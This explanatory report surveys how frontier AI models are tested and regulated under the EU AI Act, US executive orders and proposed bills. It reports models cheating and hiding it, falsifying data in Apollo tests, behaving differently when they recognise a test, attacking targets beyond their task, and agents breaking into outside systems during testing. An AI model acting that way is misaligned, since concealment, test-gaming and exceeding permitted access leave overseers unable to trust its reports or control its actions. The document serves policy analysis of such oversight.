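METR also disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

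Sol cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done, but METR found this somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught this behaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional pre-deployment testing cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides its bad behaviour better, since that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

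### When the model recognises the test

This worry is greater if models can tell tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually detect it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour. It also reports that this kind of reasoning increased while OpenAI was training o3 and later models to be more capable. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which also published the study.

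System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include measurements of evaluation awareness. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work to see what Astra would have done. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Apollo, which had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, found it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, had shown it in 27.7% at the high setting.

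In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With that many runs, the sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but Apollo wanted to know how Astra would behave outside the scenario. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how well its conduct fits what its developers intend), given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time for testing.

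OpenAI checked whether test awareness could explain Astra's good results. In the replays, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 53% less often for Astra than for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion of a test, the reduction was about 57%. This is decent evidence of a real improvement, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.6 voiced such suspicions less often than its predecessor. But in a system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic warned that further analysis suggested the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Published rates of voiced suspicion are therefore lower bounds on how often models suspect a test, and a falling rate may not mean that they suspect tests less often.

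Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack simulated targets outside its assigned task. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the environment is simulated, the result overstates the danger. The institute did not know how far this was the case and was running more experiments.

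A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens tests of propensity more than tests of ability. A driver who slows down on seeing a police car hasn't shown how he drives when the police aren't there. But knowing about the test doesn't help a model solve a hard task, so a model that completes one has shown that it can. Awareness undermines an ability test mainly if the model deliberately performs badly, which retraining can partly remedy.

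Developers do not always allow for this when they report on propensity. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's report is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence supports. Anthropic rated the risk from the model's alignment "very low", but the critique objects that the behavioural measures behind this rating might not measure what they were meant to, partly because of evaluation awareness. It does not claim that the model was unsafe.

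METR focused on ability in its work on Sol because it thinks limited ability is the main thing preventing current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. As long as that is true, regulators don't need a reliable test of propensity.

### Failing an easy test

Safety tests give stronger evidence when a model fails at something easy. Luca Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) uses the example of the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach an untrained person to make a biological weapon. The company could start with a test of knowledge. In one such test, run by the British institute, leading models did as well as biology PhD students who had spent an hour on each question and could look things up. This result does not show that the models are dangerous, because making anything in a laboratory also requires adapting a written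 procedure until it works. Future House, a research organisation, had tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had failed, and they did much worse than a PhD-level researcher.

For Righetti, this second result would be reason enough to release the model. A model that cannot troubleshoot a failed procedure probably won't be much help to a terrorist trying to carry out that procedure. "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", he writes, but a model that succeeds may or may not be dangerous, since many harder steps remain. This is the reasoning behind rule-out tests, though Righetti doesn't use the term.

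This is a good answer to critics who treat every clean result as worthless, but it depends on the testers having tried hard to help the model pass. Righetti mentions in a footnote that the human experts in the Future House test could use tools and the models couldn't, and that web search or extra training might have improved the models' scores. Naptime exposed the same weakness. Another footnote cites Naptime as a sign of how fast models improve, comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2% in the original test with GPT-4 Turbo's 71% with the new tools. Most of that rise came from the tools, since GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5% without them.

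People also disagree about how worrying it is when a model passes. Righetti points out that a beginner takes months to learn basic laboratory skills such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid. A commenter on the post, who had learned to do this as a high-school student, called the need for such skills "a very thin line of defense".

Righetti wanted developers to prepare for models that pass existing tests. He proposed a trial in which people without training would try to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, a secure laboratory and perhaps three months. He warned that without a test that hard, models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

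### When developers cannot rule it out

Models began passing the easy tests at about the time Righetti had suggested. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pandemic pathogens. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Ho and Berg, reports that Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. Anthropic called the protections precautionary because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible.

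OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, similarly said that, given early results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. According to its *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model did reach this level.

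In both cases the company took precautions because it was uncertain. That is the opposite of false confidence, and a far better use of testing than a pass mark. But the companies were following their own policies, and they decided when they could no longer rule out a danger. Whether Astra can break into "many" well-defended systems is partly a matter of judgement, and the first public sign that a company has judged wrongly might be an attack.

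The earlier reasoning also recurs at the higher threshold. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had made the same judgement about Mythos 5 in June, but its *Claude Fable 5* system card called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

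Anthropic again concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, was below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* noted how much the public evidence depended on labor-intensive tests. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May. Tests with human experts are probably the right kind for this question, but they are slow and expensive, and a handful of participants cannot show much about small effects.

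Righetti's argument is as valid as it was in 2024, but it now applies to fewer of the models that regulators worry about. It is still a reason not to be alarmed by small or weak models, or about abilities that even the best models clearly lack. Anthropic wrote, for example, that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. But the leading developers can no longer make the argument about their strongest models when the concern is hacking or help with known biological weapons.

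In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher, predicted that "inability arguments", which call a model safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, would soon fail. Developers would then have to test their safeguards and show that they can stop a capable model from doing harm. These tests need not rely on the model's good intentions, because testers can play the attacker. But a safeguard has to work every time, so developers would still have to estimate how often rare failures occur. Any claim that the model would not try to cause harm is a claim about propensity, the kind of claim that evaluation awareness undermines most.

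### What "state of the art" can require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use tests that reflect the "state of the art". A duty like this could prevent much of what went wrong with GPT-4 Turbo. It could require developers to give a model suitable tools and repeated attempts, to test it without its safeguards, and to train a version specifically for the dangerous task. Regulators could also insist that the scoring rules be published with the results under each plausible rule, so that nobody could report the 11.3-hour result without the 270-hour one. They could give outside testers more than three days and prevent the developer from vetoing their conclusions.

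The duty does not help where no suitable test exists. METR's test was among the best available measures of a model's ability to work alone, and it could not measure Sol. No test in use can show whether a model that behaves well would still do so if it were sure that nobody was watching. The shortage of tests may get worse. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing are making it harder for testers to keep up, while models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

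Anyone applying the standard also has to judge what the state of the art is when the test is run. In April 2024, CyberSecEval 2 was new, came from one of the largest AI companies, and offered what Bhatt and colleagues called the widest-ranging tests of their kind. A developer who used it to show that GPT-4 Turbo was poor at hacking could reasonably have claimed to meet the standard. Glazunov and Brand published the Naptime results that June.

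## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act places four duties on the companies ("providers") behind the most capable general-purpose models, those with what it calls systemic risk. One duty is to test the models with state-of-the-art tools. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes systemic risk as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale, with effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

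### Which models the duties cover

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of July 2026 a model has systemic risk if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission must update this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted guidance on these duties gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model the duties cover.

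A company whose training run exceeds the computing threshold has the extra duties even if testers miss a dangerous ability in its model. But the company can contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present such a risk. A clean test result could therefore take a model out of the stricter rules. The Commission would be wise to accept only the kind of evidence that a rule-out test provides.

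### Four duties, one of them testing

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The remaining duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

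A provider that tested a model thoroughly and found a danger would still break the law if it did nothing to reduce the risk. But Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run or how many trials are enough. For those details, providers mostly turn to a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was one of the chairs for the Safety and Security chapter. Markus Anderljung, who had argued in 2023 for mandatory risk assessment before release, was a vice-chair. Signing the Code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

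A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) starts by writing a framework, a document explaining how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards needed at each, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. During development, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points, such as a given amount of training computation. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

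Before release the company must also do a full risk assessment, which begins with a list of possible risks. The company draws on similar models, past incidents and near misses, and anything the AI Office or its scientific panel has passed on. The Code always requires the list to include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; attacks on computer systems; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The company then writes scenarios for each risk. Outsiders can add to the list, which partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's worry that evaluators work from an incomplete list of threats, but they cannot add a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

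Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers background information, for instance by reviewing the literature or checking the model's training data for signs of tampering. It tests the model, works out how harm could happen, estimates how likely and severe it would be, and monitors the model after release. Test results are therefore one input to the risk estimate.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Code requires the company to set clear, measurable thresholds for each risk and explain how they guide its decisions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance. The number of trials without a failure that a company needs depends on the failure rate it will accept, so two companies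 could test equally dangerous models with equal care, and one could release its model while the other held back.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safety or security measures and repeat the assessment from the beginning. The Code also requires it to decide, using its own criteria, whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) describes these as "go/no-go" decisions. The company reports the measures and processes it has used to the AI Office, and must keep records that would help it reconstruct a serious incident. It must review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable.

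### Outside evaluators and similar models

The Code also requires companies to have independent external evaluators assess their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators must get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Most outside testers have had much less. Such access would help with METR's worry about models that hide bad behaviour.

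A company may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts. Testers were already struggling to keep up with new models in 2026, so companies may come to rely on this exception often. The second is when its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this depends on comparable benchmark results and shared characteristics such as architecture. Usually only the company that built both models has that information, so this exception mostly helps companies that release a series of related models.

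It makes sense not to repeat every test after a small update, but the exception lets a company carry a clean result, and any mistakes in it, from one model to the next. If testers didn't bring out the older model's full ability, a similar score for the newer one is no reassurance. Two models' scores can also be similar under one scoring rule and different under another, as those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 were on METR's test.

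The drafters changed these rules several times. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* describes a first draft that called for independent testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office and other outside evaluators. By March 2025, mandatory external assessment was "fiercely contested", according to the *Position Statement* (2025) from interface, a European think tank, which argued that strict third-party assessment was vital.

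The Act does not explicitly require external audits, as The Decoder noted. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies that rely on the Code to show compliance have little room to disagree with her, but a company that has not signed the Code could argue that its own adversarial testing satisfies Article 55.

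### What compliance proves

Following the Code helps a company show that it has met its duties, but the Code states that this is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, counts for more. Under *Article 55*, a company that does so is presumed to comply with its duties as far as the standard covers them. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

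None of this certifies a model as safe. The presumption concerns legal compliance, and a compliant company can still release a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a company truthfully advertises that it follows the EU's safety code, many people will assume that EU officials have checked the model. This is probably the easiest way for the Act to create false confidence, and most of the people who might be misled will not see the Code's disclaimer.

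The Act has a more formal procedure for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Some providers do this themselves, while others need an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, to do it and issue a certificate. The provider then signs a declaration that the system meets the rules and attaches the CE mark also found on toys. The final Act doesn't extend conformity assessment to powerful general-purpose models, though Convergence Analysis, in its 2024 review of AI regulation, read a draft as doing so.

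A CE mark is much easier to mistake for proof of safety than a line in a company's report. But a high-risk system has a stated purpose, so an assessor can check how well it does that job under known conditions. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one purpose, so no test could support everything a certificate would imply about it. Critics who want stricter rules for these models should probably ask for something other than a certificate.

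### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when a company's answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This lets a public authority check a company's clean result without depending on the company's goodwill.

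A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Commission can also fine companies for supplying misleading information or breaking the Act's other rules, but only if they acted intentionally or negligently. It must let the company respond to its preliminary findings and take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The detailed procedure was still a draft in October 2026. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

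The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first choice of tool, and says that it will use its powers where these are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

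By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, in both cases during testing. In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first real trial of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

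On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) and about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

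The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". Four months is short for a case of this size, but the Commission had not yet used any power to check the companies' answers for itself.

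### Is it only paper assurance?

Three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 together with researchers including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. Virkkunen's remarks support their case, since even an honest company cannot accurately report what its agents are doing if it doesn't know.

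Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that testing a model as a black box does not give enough assurance, and that outside evaluators need to look inside it. The Code provides for such access only when a company uses outside evaluators.

Defenders say the Code already requires much more than testing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies usually just compare test results with capability thresholds, whereas the Code requires them to estimate the actual risk. Companies must also decide in advance which capability levels would be unacceptable, so they have less freedom to adjust their standards when a profitable model is ready for release. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, which outsiders can examine.

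Deciding in advance helps only if companies don't rewrite their decisions later. The Code lets them update their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why, and notify the AI Office. The defenders have a stronger case for incident reporting and cybersecurity, which help even if every test missed the danger. The summer's incidents gave the Commission reasons to question OpenAI and Anthropic regardless of their test results. But incident reports help only if the Commission follows up. Bengio, who helped to draft the Code, seems to agree. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, he signed an open letter urging the Commission to make full use of its powers.

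### Four answers

A provider's testing duties depend partly on when the Act begins to apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that view, the law takes effect only once containment has failed. Article 55 may offer a better argument for applying the Act to tests, since it includes risks that stem from development. The Commission could then treat an escape as evidence that the company had not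 assessed those risks properly.

The Act exempts certain models that companies use only for their own internal processes, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It is less clear how these rules apply when a company uses a model only at its offices in California.

The provider does most of the testing. Outside evaluators have a role under the Code, but the provider may choose and pay them, which creates conflicts of interest. The AI Office can test models itself or appoint experts to do so, but it has no duty to test a model before release.

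After a bad result, the provider must reduce the risk, and under the Code it should not proceed while the risk remains unacceptable by its own criteria. No authority has to approve the release. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but under Article 93 it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The burden of proof therefore falls largely on the regulator, which would need to find a danger that the provider had missed or played down.

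After a clean result, the provider can release the model but must keep monitoring it. The Code's introductory principles allow methods below the state of the art only where these can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, and they invoke the precautionary principle where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. Read strictly, this means that a provider should not rule out a risk merely because a model behaved well in a test it may have recognised. The provider makes that judgement first, and the AI Office sees its reasoning only in the provider's own reports.

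## Federal testing in the United States: two executive orders, an accord and the bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a law like the EU's AI Act, so federal policy on testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) has come mostly from presidents. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can cancel it in a day. By December 2026 two presidents had issued orders on testing, six companies had signed a voluntary accord, and several bills that would let the government block a dangerous model had been left for a new Congress.

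### The order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. The definition set no minimum effort, so either a two-day exercise or a six-month campaign could meet it.

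The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they were training very large models, how they protected the weights, and what their red-team tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

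The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for writing guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report any results, good or bad, on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication. Their own staff could run every test. A company that got a bad result also had to describe what it had done to reduce the risk, but the order gave nobody the power to stop a release. Companies received no certificate for a clean result.

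This design gave the public few reasons for false confidence, because no official approved anything. Companies also had to report throughout development, so the government could learn of a danger long before release. Its weakness was that an official who read an alarming report would have needed another law to act on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

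### Thirty days of voluntary access

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In its opening lines he credited his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers.

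Under the order, companies may give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners (outside organisations that get early access). According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May allowed 90 days, and an early draft would have made the arrangement mandatory. The signed order excludes mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits for new models.

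The order assigns the testing to capable people. Barnett and Thiergart had worried that private evaluators would find fewer dangerous uses than national intelligence services could, but under the order an intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), does the testing itself. It works with NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure.

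The three agencies also build a classified benchmark, and a model qualifies for review only if it scores above a threshold that the NSA sets. Biden's threshold counted the operations in a training run, whereas a benchmark score depends on the tools, prompts and attempts that testers give the model. If they give it too little help, a dangerous model can score below the threshold and miss the more careful review that would have exposed the mistake. Secrecy makes such an error hard for outsiders to spot. It makes sense to keep the questions secret, since developers might train on them and attackers might learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to the rules for what happens after a result.

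The administration has kept those rules secret too. It finished the testing framework in early August, but an official who confirmed this gave no details of the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

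A company that gets a bad result from a voluntary review therefore has no published duty to act on it. The agencies do help choose the trusted partners, which gives them some influence over who gets the model next. A company with a clean result can release the model and truthfully announce that the NSA had it for a month. Most people would assume the NSA had found it safe, but they could not check how long the agency had tested it or what it had looked for.

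### What happens before a release

The government's practice may differ from its formal rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (December 2026) wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has a kind of licensing, even though the order behind the current approach rules licensing out.

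There is some evidence for their view. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were so advanced that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems". Lieu was promoting his own bill, but the episode suggests that the government can halt a model without any AI statute. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with officials. According to Tom's Hardware, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk shortly before the Mythos preview came out. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say in who gets early access against companies it has quarrelled with.

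But other evidence suggests that not every developer has to wait for approval. In a speech on 17 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called for mandatory reviews and argued that voluntary testing was no substitute, according to the news site MeriTalk. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" within the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

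Review is probably best understood as voluntary, with companies aware that the government has other ways to stop them. That could be a real safeguard, since a developer may well hold back a model that worries the NSA. But the public learns very little from it. A formal licence has criteria, a date and a signature, but when the government does not intervene, an observer cannot tell whether officials tested the model thoroughly, tested it badly or did not test it at all. Once the government has blocked one company's models, people may also read its silence about the next model as approval.

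### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

The companies and the administration agreed on deadlines on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By the same date, it is to announce how it will implement internal controls, including some to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

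No law requires companies to meet these dates, and there is no penalty for missing them. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. Those standards are the companies' own, and an auditor can confirm that a company follows them even if they are weak.

Under the accord, an auditor who monitors controls inside the company may see how it uses a model before release, whereas the June order concerns only the last 30 days of that period. But the company hires the auditor and decides what to do about a bad finding. After a clean audit, it can say that an independent firm has checked its safety, which tells customers nothing unless they know what the firm examined.

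Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, does not think that technology billionaires can reliably police themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press, "As the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them." This difficulty applies to compulsory audits too, because a law that makes a company hire an auditor cannot provide the auditor with tests that work.

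### Five proposals for a law

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and Trahan has since revised it. In early December Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act. The same week Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

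Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | Who tests or checks | Who can block a model | On what showing | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | Commerce, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Public reports, incident reports, audits |
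| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | None: no release without approval | A licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Liability, human oversight, limits on the pace of development |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, until the developer follows NSA recommendations | An NSA recommendation made in time | Information on training, safety tests and release plans |
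| Anthropic's draft | The developer, and outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Safety plans, public reports, whistleblower protection, incident reports |

*Compiled from Hashim and colleagues, MeriTalk, Crowell & Moring and Baker Botts.*

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act sets requirements by developer size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual independent audit, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The very largest developers are subject to the licensed verifiers.

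According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would have to report each new model's capabilities, uses and risk assessments before or when they release it. They could redact material to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The verifier judges whether the developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it, and a separate auditor certifies that the company follows it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this arrangement because the law doesn't have to contain detailed technical standards. Specialists can revise their methods as models change, while Commerce sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only when a catastrophe is imminent.

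Together, the two findings don't show that the company's models are safe, though they may sound as if they do. A verifier can approve a plan, and an auditor can confirm that staff carried out each step, without anyone having a test that could rule out the danger. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed supporting the bill, argues that the government should license private verifiers rather than fund its own testers because "the tests don't exist yet". This is a reasonable argument for paying many specialists to invent tests, but it is also a reason to doubt the certificates they issue in the first few years.

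Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers models that a company uses only internally, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Washington Examiner op-ed, a state or federal attorney general could also ask a court to block a product that a verifier had found too dangerous. In both cases someone has to show a danger, so a developer whose tests were inconclusive can go ahead.

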